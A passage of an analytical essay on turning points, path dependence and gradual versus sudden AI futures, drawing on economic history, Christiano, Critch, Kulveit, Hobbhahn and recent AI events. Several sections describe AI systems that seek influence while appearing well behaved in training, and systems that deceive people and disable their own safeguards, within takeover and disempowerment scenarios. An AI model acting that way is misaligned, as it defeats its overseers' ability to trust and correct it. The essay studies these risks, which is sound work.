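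Later revisions removed most of the turning point from the statistics. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard estimates in 1962. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley, working separately at first, recalculated them. The table compares Deane and Cole's estimates with those in Crafts's 1985 book.

| Period | Growth of output per person a year, Deane and Cole | Growth of output per person a year, Crafts |
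|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.08% | 0.35% |
| 1801–1831 | 1.61% | 0.52% |

Output per person doubles between 1780 and 1831 at the older growth rates, but rises by about a quarter at the newer ones. Crafts also found that investment took about seventy years to rise from 5.7 to 11.7 per cent of national income, whereas Rostow had allowed two decades.

Much of the revision to estimates of British industrial growth came from giving cotton less weight. Cotton grew far faster than anything else, but in 1770 it made up under 3 per cent of industry, and older indices had given it a larger share. To see why the weight matters, suppose one industry with 2 per cent of an economy's output grows by 8 per cent a year and everything else grows by 1 per cent. The whole economy grows by about 1.1 per cent in the first year, 1.9 per cent a year after thirty years and 4.7 per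 cent after sixty. The new industry doubles every nine years from the start, but someone watching only total output would notice little change in growth for about thirty years.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992), replied that national totals are a poor guide because they miss new products, much of the work of women and children, and regions that were transformed while others stood still. Javier Cuenca Esteban argued in 1994 that cotton prices had fallen faster than Crafts and Harley assumed, which would mean that real output grew faster than they estimated. Crafts and Harley disputed his prices. Peter Temin pointed out in 1997 that Britain exported many manufactures besides cotton and iron, so invention must have been more widespread than the slow growth in national totals suggests. Crafts and Harley denied that growth had jumped suddenly, but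 they never denied that there had been a revolution of some kind. On Crafts's figures, the share of working men employed in industry doubled between 1760 and 1840.

Slow growth doesn't settle whether chance mattered, either. In 1977 Crafts had argued that Britain may have industrialised before France partly by luck, since a few key inventions could have been made in either country. Rostow replied that it was no random walk. Crafts, who found a smoother growth curve, left more room for chance than Rostow, who believed in a sudden take-off. Whether growth speeds up suddenly is a separate question from whether small events decide the outcome, and this applies to AI too.

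### Three questions for a scenario

The two cases suggest three questions about any turning point in a scenario. Would a small change have altered the outcome? Would the same result have come by another route? Could people at the time have known? In *AI 2027*, a committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using the suspect system Agent-4, and the answers for that vote are mixed.

The first answer appears to be yes, since changing two votes is a very small rewrite. But the slowdown ending also needs a successful training method and a forced merger, which are much larger rewrites. Avoiding the vote altogether takes less, perhaps only one skipped safety test.

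Carr would probably class the two wavering members with Robinson's cigarettes, as causes that teach nothing general. The situation does generalise, because ten people with a rival two months behind must judge ambiguous evidence about their own most valuable product. A reader who wants to prevent such an outcome can influence who sits on the committee and what evidence it sees. But Carr's advice is for people who will face many similar cases, and this committee might face only one.

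The 1914 calculation helps with the second question. A vote to stop leaves the Chinese rival where it was, and each new system that OpenBrain builds can raise the same doubts again. If the company has to make four such decisions and has a two-in-three chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 20 per cent chance of getting all four right. Survival would then require every decision to be right, just as peace before 1914 required every crisis to end well.

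For OpenBrain's own systems, the vote is a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, because the members have real options in October that they didn't have in the spring and won't have by January. It isn't one for China's AI, which turns out misaligned in both endings. If competition would have pushed some later committee into the same mistake, the vote is closer to a tipping point, an event that can be dated but involves little choice.

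The members know the decision is important, because the safety team warns them in a memo, but they don't know whether Agent-4 is hostile or that their last real chance to change course will pass in December. People in 1914 knew less. Bond prices in London barely moved until the last week of July, almost a month after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. According to the historian E. A. Wrigley, even Adam Smith and David Ricardo, writing during the Industrial Revolution, expected growth to stop.

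If Abbott is right, nobody in the race ending could have recognised the vote as a turning point in January 2028, when the economy was booming and nothing had yet gone wrong. In the slowdown ending, the members learn that Agent-4 was deceiving them, but they can't observe the extinction they avoided, so their grandchildren could reasonably argue about whether the vote had mattered. Readers can tell whether it did only because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote both endings.

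## Choices that settle the outcome when progress is gradual

If AI improves steadily for twenty years, no one has to get everything right in one month. A government can usually reverse a bad decision a year later. But companies, armies and public agencies keep building on the decision, so reversing it gets harder each year. A routine choice can therefore settle the outcome long before anything visibly goes wrong.

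### Too late before anything happens

In a 2020 post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. The takeover itself might come years later, just as it can be too late to deflect an asteroid weeks before it hits.

He gave three examples. In one, a superhuman AI hasn't left its laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to build their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money across the economy that any attempt to slow down meets too much political opposition. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made politics so tribal that no government or company will take the danger seriously.

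The post was partly career advice. A student who needs eight years of training before she can help should compare that with the time left until the point of no return, not the time left until the takeover.

One reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. For example, a ball dropped from a roof gains roughly 10 metres per second of speed every second. A net that can stop it at up to 10 metres per second gives someone about one second to act, and a net that can stop it at up to 20 gives them about two. The reader also thought that influence over AI is lost continuously, with some lost when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't devote himself to alignment.

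Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He had meant the influence that a particular group has now, and the group reaches the point of no return when it has lost most of that influence. This makes the term usable, but the date differs from group to group. A government can still close a data centre long after a researcher's papers have stopped making a difference.

A LessWrong discussion, *AI timelines and points of no return*, considers a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still switch the AI systems off but governments no longer have the will. A commenter replies that political will comes and goes, so it may come back. That is true, but by then hospitals and banks may depend more heavily on the systems, and the same amount of will would achieve less.

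### The Pólya urn

Path dependence began as the idea that a small early advantage or a few random shocks could change the course of history, according to Page's *Path Dependence* (2006). Its simplest model is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. Before the first draw, every final share of red balls from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, but after thousands of draws the share barely moves.

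If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the final share of red will be two-thirds on average. If the first ball is black, the average is one-third. Variance measures how widely the possible final shares are spread. The first draw accounts for a third of the variance, and the first n draws account for n/(n + 2) of it.

| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Variance settled | Change in the expected final share if the latest draw had gone the other way |
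|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 33 points |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 25 points |
| 10 | 12 | 83% | 8 points |
| 50 | 52 | 96% | 2 points |
| 100 | 102 | 98% | 1 point |

The first ten draws settle five-sixths of the variance, but each adds one ball, just as the ten-thousandth will. A chart of the number of balls would be a straight line and would show no decisive moment.

Changing course also gets harder as the urn fills. Suppose a third of the balls are red and somebody wants two-thirds. They have to add as many red balls as the urn already holds, which means 3 after one draw, 12 after ten and 102 after a hundred. Change is always possible with enough red balls, but someone with only 12 to spare reaches a point of no return after the tenth draw.

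The economist Brian Arthur modeled a similar process in markets in the 1980s. Half of all buyers start out preferring technology A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. If either technology gets far enough ahead, every later buyer chooses it, including those who preferred the other. If a lead of ten buyers is enough, one technology reaches it after about a hundred buyers on average. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concluded that the winner need not be the better technology, that knowing supply and demand isn't enough to predict the winner, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily dislodge it. Unlike the urn, this model has a real threshold. A single buyer's choice crosses it, possibly without that buyer or anyone else noticing.

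The popular examples of lock-in are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape, though economists dispute whether the losing designs were better. An entry on path dependence at FindLaw says lock-in matters only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching wouldn't cost much. Much of what looks like lock-in fails this test because staying put is sensible. The test is less reassuring about AI, where the worry is that a safer arrangement is easy to adopt now but will be very hard to adopt later.

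### What closes the windows

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied this reasoning to governments. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his four reasons why politics is especially prone to positive feedback: people have to act together, institutions are densely packed, those with authority can use it to gain more, and politics is complex and opaque. All four matter for the decisions that a gradual AI scenario leaves open.

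An institution that hands its work to AI systems can take the work back as long as somebody there still knows how to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tax office does this, stops hiring, and loses a tenth of its experienced staff each year. After seven years, fewer than half of them remain. The office loses the ability to take the work back as people retire, and there may be no meeting at which anyone decides that it can't do without AI.

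Standards and liability rules, such as who pays when an AI agent loses a customer's money, are easiest to write while few contracts depend on them. Firms then invest in whatever the rules reward, and they will defend those investments. Pierson borrows an example from the economist Douglass North, in which people invest in becoming good pirates if institutions reward piracy. Late changes are possible but can take a large shock. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that Britain settled its railway "gauge war" by an Act of Parliament in 1846, whereas the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges until the Civil War helped to impose one. Some choices cannot be reversed at all, such as publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

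Computing power behaves most like the urn. A company with more chips can sell more AI and spend the revenue on still more chips. Governments can most easily influence who gets the chips before companies build the data centres and sign the power contracts. But chips go out of date within several years, so governments regain some of this influence with each new generation.

Treaties depend on inspectors finding dangerous projects, which is feasible while those projects need enormous numbers of chips (the deal in *AI 2040* relies on this). As algorithms improve, projects need fewer chips and eventually become too small to find. If the computing power needed for a given system halves every year, a government that hides 1 per cent of the world's chips could, in under seven years, build a system that would take all of them today. Governments may lose interest in a treaty sooner than that if one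 of them becomes confident of winning.

An early accident creates a chance to make changes, but it may last only weeks, until attention fades or a quick fix works well enough to remove the pressure for a better one. Climate change shows that a long warning isn't enough either. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. An AI accident would probably lead to more change if the harm came quickly, had an obvious cause and fell on the people who could have prevented it.

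These windows could close within a short time of each other. *What's going on with crunch time* uses "crunch time" to mean a concentrated period of important decisions, which may or may not happen. If it does, even a perfectly smooth takeoff would have something like a climax.

Having several chances should make disaster less likely, but how much less depends on why people miss them. Suppose disaster requires people to miss all five, and they have a 70 per cent chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all five is about 17 per cent. If the same commercial and military competition causes every miss, it could be close to 70 per cent. Pierson's reasons suggest that the misses would be linked, because a company that gains from one decision can use its new influence on the next.

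### Pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch develops his alternative to Yudkowsky's pivotal act and separates the result from the way of reaching it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

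Critch argues that a process is safer because the world changes piece by piece. But because so many institutions would have to coordinate, he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

In a comment, Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse devices and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. This is a good objection to the immune system, which would be coercive even if many governments owned it, but a weaker one to pivotal processes in general, since shared safety standards or better liability law would need far less force.

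Other replies to Critch show how much the dispute depends on the time available. One commenter complained that people who look for pivotal acts ignore gentler plans, such as a process that gets 20 per cent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If such a plan won over a fifth of the remaining developers each year, it would reach 67 per cent of all developers in five years but only 20 per cent in a one-year takeoff. A defender of pivotal acts expected the first AGI systems to destroy the world within a few years if nobody intervened. On that view, extra steps are dangerous because they slow down the most careful project and give a plan more ways to fail.

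The defender thought that most of humanity's hope lay in a pivotal act, while the commenter gave one perhaps a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution. The commenter attributed the gap to a prior belief about whether the world changes smoothly or in sharp turns. The defender rejected this, saying that some things are continuous and others aren't, so one has to examine the case at hand. That seems right, but neither could examine the case directly, because the AI systems in question didn't exist.

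### The people who might fight back

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks gradual scenarios are weak in a different way, because hardly anyone in them resists. His August 2026 paper examines two, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which small harms or handovers add up until people have lost control. As he reads them, every feedback loop makes matters worse.

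He considers this implausible because disruptive technologies have often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and strikes in the creative industries. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or autonomy to AI.

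The conflict could start before advanced AI exists. When customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. In the same way, people who expect superintelligence may ban AI research, race to build it first or take to the streets. Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expected approach of a technological one. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest doesn't count. Such a reaction could even prevent the breakthrough that people feared.

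Such a break could be sudden even if opinion changes slowly. Jedlička cites a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needs one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the riot stops at a single person. The two crowds have almost the same opinions, so a survey of their average mood would show little difference.

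Jedlička doesn't claim to know when this would happen. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public does.

### How a gradualist could answer

The gradualists' best answer is that people may resist and lose. By Jedlička's own account, Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. Workers have usually had power because employers needed their labour and governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers. If AI fills those roles, a strike does the employer little harm. Even the Luddites, whose employers still needed workers, had little lasting effect.

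Conflict can also speed up the loss of control. Hostile countries or parties each have a reason to give more decisions to AI if it helps them win. Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to go different ways, which could preserve human control somewhere, but the places that slow down could also lose influence to those that don't.

The idea of a social singularity is also hard to test. It covers reactions that speed AI up, slow it down or stop it, so almost any strong response would fit. Jedlička gives no measure of how strong a response must be, and he says he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a procedure for writing scenarios. Anyone using the idea would have to specify details such as which policy would change and how large a movement it would take.

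His criticism still identifies a real gap. A story in which billions of people give up control without a serious fight needs an explanation, and so does one in which two committee members decide the future. The gradualists' explanation depends on timing, because protest can also lose its power. A general strike might stop a country while its economy still runs on human work, but an equally large one fifteen years later might barely slow it down.

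## Futures with many actors and no climax

In some accounts of AI's future, firms, governments and consumers hand work to AI through many ordinary decisions, and the outcome depends on all of those decisions together, not on a leading laboratory or a committee vote. Anyone writing such an account has to explain what keeps events moving in one direction when nobody is in charge.

### Measurable goals and automated managers

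Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future in which organisations get much better at whatever they can measure as AI improves. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that succeed. It can't learn in the same way whether Alice would give Bob the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the answer. In this future, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People correct the measures for a while, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for them, and they leave that job to AI as well.

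Countries that slow down fall behind in wealth and military power. Elsewhere people get richer, and well-informed observers honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the process looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

In the second part, some AI systems want influence. They do well in training because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence, so their scores look the same as those of systems with the intended goal. Developers who favour systems that seem well behaved end up rewarding the ability to seem well behaved. Christiano adds that dealing promptly with every small failure could make things worse, because people may never see a medium-sized failure that frightens them into a larger response.

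In Critch's 2021 production web scenario, researchers publish a method that lets software manage staff, and competing firms sell products based on it. Managers automate most of their own jobs. The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. By the time people agree that these companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The story begins with a breakthrough, but no single company gains a lasting lead because the researchers publish it.

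### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that the future could go badly even if no AI system seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because both depend on people's work. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns a wage too. If AI does the work, most people lose their income and the influence it gives them over what the economy produces.

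Governments would also need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to the people they govern. A government could similarly live on taxes from AI companies. It could also use AI police and soldiers, which wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Norway shows that oil money needn't have this effect, though it was a democracy before it found oil.

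The third example is culture. Harmful ideologies have always had a limit, because one that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. That limit weakens if AI systems can spread ideas too. A small early case is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data. Models from other companies now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

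If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The most useful part of the argument explains why this might fail: people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so they would lose political power even as the income made up for their lost economic power.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread gradually, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it, and both from the slower work of adopting those products and reorganising around them. Each stage has its own delays, especially where mistakes can kill, so they expect the changes to take decades. They expect people to remain in control and supervising AI to become a larger part of people's work.

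The main disagreement is about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose to firms that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will usually be bad for business, and that regulators can act where it isn't. Each view could be right for some industries. A hospital that lets AI make fatal mistakes will probably face lawsuits, while an investment fund that drops human review may trade faster than its rivals.

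A future with many actors can also be fast. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, imagines that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so wages fall to roughly the cost of running another copy. Because the economy can manufacture workers as well as machines, it doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans live on their investments. This era might last only a year or two, too short a time for most outside institutions to respond. Even so, no company or copy ever dominates.

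### Many dangers at once

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". She proposes an alternative, in which smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. According to Jedlička, her worked example combines manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, a loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. Researchers usually treat these as social problems, separate from existential risk, and Kasirzadeh aims to connect the two.

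The harms in Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) arrive much faster. At least three AI companies are within six months of one another, and staff and secrets move between them. Their systems behave well enough to be extremely useful, but nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. The systems regularly try to deceive people or switch off their own safeguards. Developers keep using them because they are very good at coding and no single incident seems serious enough to justify stopping.

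The step from these systems to superintelligence takes six months to three years. During that time, several dangers become serious at once. Countries might go to war, a malicious group might design a pandemic, a company or a country might become powerful enough to seize control, or an AI system might do so. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. Each actor behaves understandably given its incentives and blames somebody else for the race.

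### A recession seen from 2028

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), also known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", brought a many-actor scenario to Wall Street in February 2026. It is written as an investment memo dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak. The firm calls this a scenario, not a prediction.

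In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The people who lose their jobs spend less, so companies that sell to them earn less and cut more jobs. A recession would normally reduce investment, but CitriniResearch gives an example of how AI investment could keep growing. A company that spends $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI cuts its staff spending to $70 million and raises its AI spending to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million.

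The trouble then spreads through lending. Software companies default on their loans because their customers have fewer employees and can build their own tools. Life insurers hold some of those loans, and banks start to doubt mortgages that depend on thirty years of steady professional income.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip in share prices that week might have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) reports the trading firm's reply. Its strategist, Frank Flight, argued that companies won't adopt AI as fast as it improves, and that replacing office workers in large numbers would raise the price of computing power until some people were cheaper than machines. He also argued that total demand could collapse only if the owners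 of AI spent almost none of their gains, whereas profits are normally reinvested, taxed or spent.

Flight's point about demand is a strong objection to the idea of a permanent slump, but a weaker one to the idea that workers would suffer. During the "Engels' pause" in the Industrial Revolution, British output per person grew while wages stagnated. A company's spending on a data centre still counts as demand, but it doesn't replace the income of a manager who has lost their job.

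### Telling a story without a main character

These scenarios have no leading lab, so the writers have to give readers something else to follow. Christiano writes about kinds of institution, such as corporations, investors and police forces, and describes how things look to the general public and to intellectual elites, neither of whom fully understands what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues analyze the economy, culture and the state in nearly the same steps, starting with how each works now and ending with a mild and a severe outcome. They use no characters or dates, which makes their argument easy to check but hard to picture. They do occasionally offer a comparison, such as likening people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm.

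Hobbhahn gives dates for AI progress but describes governments, armies, foreign powers and the public mostly through a list of conditions. No item looks like the turning point, and much of the list could be reordered without changing the story.

CitriniResearch tells its story through statistics and invented headlines attributed to real organisations such as Bloomberg and Reuters. One headline reports 487,000 new claims for unemployment benefit. Individuals appear only as examples, such as a product manager at Salesforce who loses a $180,000 job and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. CitriniResearch then asks readers to multiply her case by a few hundred thousand. She matters because so many others are in her position, unlike the committee members in *AI 2027*, who face a choice nobody else can make.

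These techniques don't remove the problem of persuasive detail. A reader who might question "unemployment rises sharply" may accept "10.2 per cent", even though the exact figure is far less likely to be right.

### Which accounts keep a climax

A climax can come when the outcome is already nearly certain, on the day when everyone sees the damage. The table therefore treats climaxes and decisive moments as separate questions.

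| Account | Is there a climax? | Does it decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, part 1 | No | No |
| Christiano, part 2 | Usually, a cascade of failures | Partly, since another shock could also set it off |
| Critch, production web | No, though people realise too late | No |
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* | Only at the start, when brain copying begins to work | It starts the era, but no single actor controls what follows |
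| Kulveit and colleagues | No single event | No |
| Kasirzadeh | Yes, a trigger and a collapse | Mostly not, since society is already fragile |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No | No |
| Hobbhahn | Yes, at least one danger becomes a catastrophe | It decides which catastrophe happens |
| CitriniResearch | Yes, a market crash in November 2027 | No, it speeds up what is already happening |

Christiano's first part comes closest to describing a future without a single decisive moment. But he says only that there may be no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, so there could still be a point of no return that nobody notices.

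In part 2 of "What Failure Looks Like," Paul Christiano expects the catastrophe during a crisis, because that is when recovery first becomes impossible. A few automated systems fail, their failures put others in unfamiliar conditions, and those fail too. He also describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. Both versions depend on AI having spread widely beforehand. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the familiar story, with the same problems occurring inside one lab.

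Kasirzadeh's trigger works differently from the vote in *AI 2027*. Suppose that only a shock with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening could destroy a society in the first year, and that accumulating damage doubles the risk every year. The society has an 88 per cent chance of surviving the first seven years but only a 28 per cent chance of surviving ten. By the ninth year, a shock that comes about every four years would be enough to destroy it. People could date a collapse that year to the day, but preventing the shock that caused it would have delayed the collapse by at most two years. Such a trigger resembles Capoccia and Kelemen's tipping points, where the people present have little power over what happens.

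Even formal definitions of gradual risks can end with a trigger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or defining event causes, but in the same passage defines it as disruptions that build up until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe".

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario with no trigger, but their paper includes a chart in which wages rise for years and then collapse before AI can do every task. Steady automation could produce this without anyone making a decisive choice. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 900 machines, each able to do one unit of work a day. Every product needs one unit of work, spread evenly over all tasks, and machines can do only the automated ones. When half the tasks are automated, the workers can finish their half of 200 products a day.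 Their labour is the bottleneck, so they can earn up to 2 products each. At 80 per cent automation the figure is 5, and at 90 per cent it is 10. Beyond that, there are too few machines to do all the automated work, so some workers have to compete with them and wages fall to 1, which is what a machine produces. Wages in a real economy would fall less abruptly because firms can rearrange work, but steady automation could still cause a sudden and painful drop.

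CitriniResearch uses the phrase "point of no return" for an April 2027 earnings report in which Mastercard blames AI shopping agents for slower growth, but the phrase refers to the payments business, not the whole economy. The memo has a crash and several turning points but leaves the outcome open. It stops before the mortgage market has cracked, and CitriniResearch writes that people can still find a way out.

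### Vagueness, evidence and advice

Critics can fairly complain that some of these accounts are vague about mechanisms. Kasirzadeh says risks could cross critical thresholds but leaves others to set them. Jedlička objects that hardly anyone in the gradual accounts fights back. Hobbhahn admits he has no good answer when people ask for the exact story of how AI goes wrong.

Christiano replies that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely, which is the conjunction problem again. That justifies leaving out which cyberattack starts the cascade, but not why people can't fix the measures that AI systems optimize, because the whole argument depends on that step. A story can also include opposition and still be specific. A reader of Hobbhahn's post sketched one in which voters reject a basic income because they want their jobs back, and the government bans automation. The jobs don't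 return, because countries that still allow automation take over the export markets.

A harder objection is that the early stages of losing control look like success. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and Kulveit and colleagues expect strong growth, less crime and better public services. Ten good years would fit their accounts as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's. A scenario's form doesn't constrain its outcome much either. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (2026) copies the form of CitriniResearch's memo, including its title and date, but puts unemployment at 3.1 per cent.

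Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by proposing to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular content that AI creates. Increases in these measures would show that people were doing less. To test the theory, one would also have to check whether governments and companies became less responsive to people as the measures rose. If they stayed just as responsive, that would be evidence against the theory.

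CitriniResearch's scenario is easier to test because it has dates and figures. Citadel Securities pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11 per cent higher in early 2026 than a year before. This counts against the scenario's claim that AI layoffs were already under way, but in the scenario software postings don't fall sharply until the last two months of 2026.

The third complaint is that these accounts give little guidance, and Hobbhahn makes it about his own. He writes, "This scenario is unsatisfying." He would rather have a single component that clearly mattered most, so that he could reason backwards from it and concentrate on a few problems. He doesn't believe there is one, since he expects every problem to intensify at the same time. He would have preferred to write a different scenario, which I take as a sign that he is reporting what he expects.

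Kulveit and colleagues also concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Beyond measurement, they recommend limiting how much influence AI systems accumulate, strengthening human control over important institutions, and studying how to align whole societies as well as individual AI systems. Much of this work falls to people who don't work on AI, such as tax officials and political scientists. Hobbhahn's more urgent advice is for AI safety researchers. He wants more of them to adopt a "triage mode" as evidence for short timelines grows, reducing risk where they can and being wary of projects that have no clear way of helping within a year.

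## Whether recent AI events behaved like turning points

Since 2022, commentators have called several events in AI turning points, often on the day they happened. Four questions help check whether they were right. Did a number that people were already tracking depart from its earlier trend? Were companies or governments still acting differently months later, and giving something up to do so? Would the change now be hard to undo? Did people see at the time that the event mattered?

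The last test is too easy for the events below because they are famous, and a turning point that nobody noticed would not be on the list. For the question about conduct, promises count only once somebody has acted on them, because they are easy to make.

### ChatGPT, OpenAI's boardroom and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Epoch AI dates its GPT-3.5 score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to March 2022, about eight months before the public noticed the capability. In November, OpenAI added a free web page where anyone could type a question. An estimated 100 million people were using it by January, and by the spring Google and Anthropic had chatbots of their own. OpenAI could have taken the page down in December 2022, but doing so six months later would only have sent its users to competitors.

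On 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's six-person board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and five days later Altman had his job back. Three of the four directors then left the board. The top score on the index didn't change during the crisis, which fell in the middle of GPT-4's record run as the best model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

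The closest real event to the committee vote in *AI 2027* is the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023, which people outside the board reversed within a week. They could reverse it because OpenAI was worth little without its researchers. In the scenario, AI does the research by the time of the vote, so a threat to resign would carry much less weight. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence against a decisive vote than it looks.

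DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. But R1 never held the record on Epoch AI's index, which passed from OpenAI's o1 (142.7, December 2024) to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6, end of March 2025). The record rose 2 points in those three and a half months, about half the usual pace, and OpenAI's o3 made up the shortfall in April. Nvidia's shares passed their January high in June.

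R1 may have changed OpenAI's approach to open models. Soon after R1's release, Altman said the company needed a different approach, and in August 2025 it published its first open-weight language models since 2019. R1 was probably one of several reasons for the change. Nobody can withdraw R1, because copies are on computers all over the world.

The clearest break in the index came when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, an event most lists of AI shocks leave out. Since then, the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. OpenAI's o1, released in December, scored 6 points higher than o1-mini, released in September, which is a year's progress at the slower rate. The estimate for o1-mini is rough, with a 90 per cent interval from 133 to 138. Specialists noticed the change, but it didn't lead to a share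 price collapse or a government summit.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not make it generally available. thezvi thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models show that the rate of AI progress is rising. He says that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate, though he doubted this even at the time.

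Public scores have since moved above the trend too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Extending the 14-point trend from o3's score in April 2025 gives about 169 for that month, so Fable 5.2 was roughly four months ahead of the trend. If the index did break from its trend in 2026, it may have done so in the autumn, well after Mythos.

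Epoch AI saw a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos and took it as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch data showing that cyber incidents have stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. More disclosures need not mean more attacks, because finding a flaw helps whoever fixes it as well as whoever exploits it.

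Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June out of caution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release.

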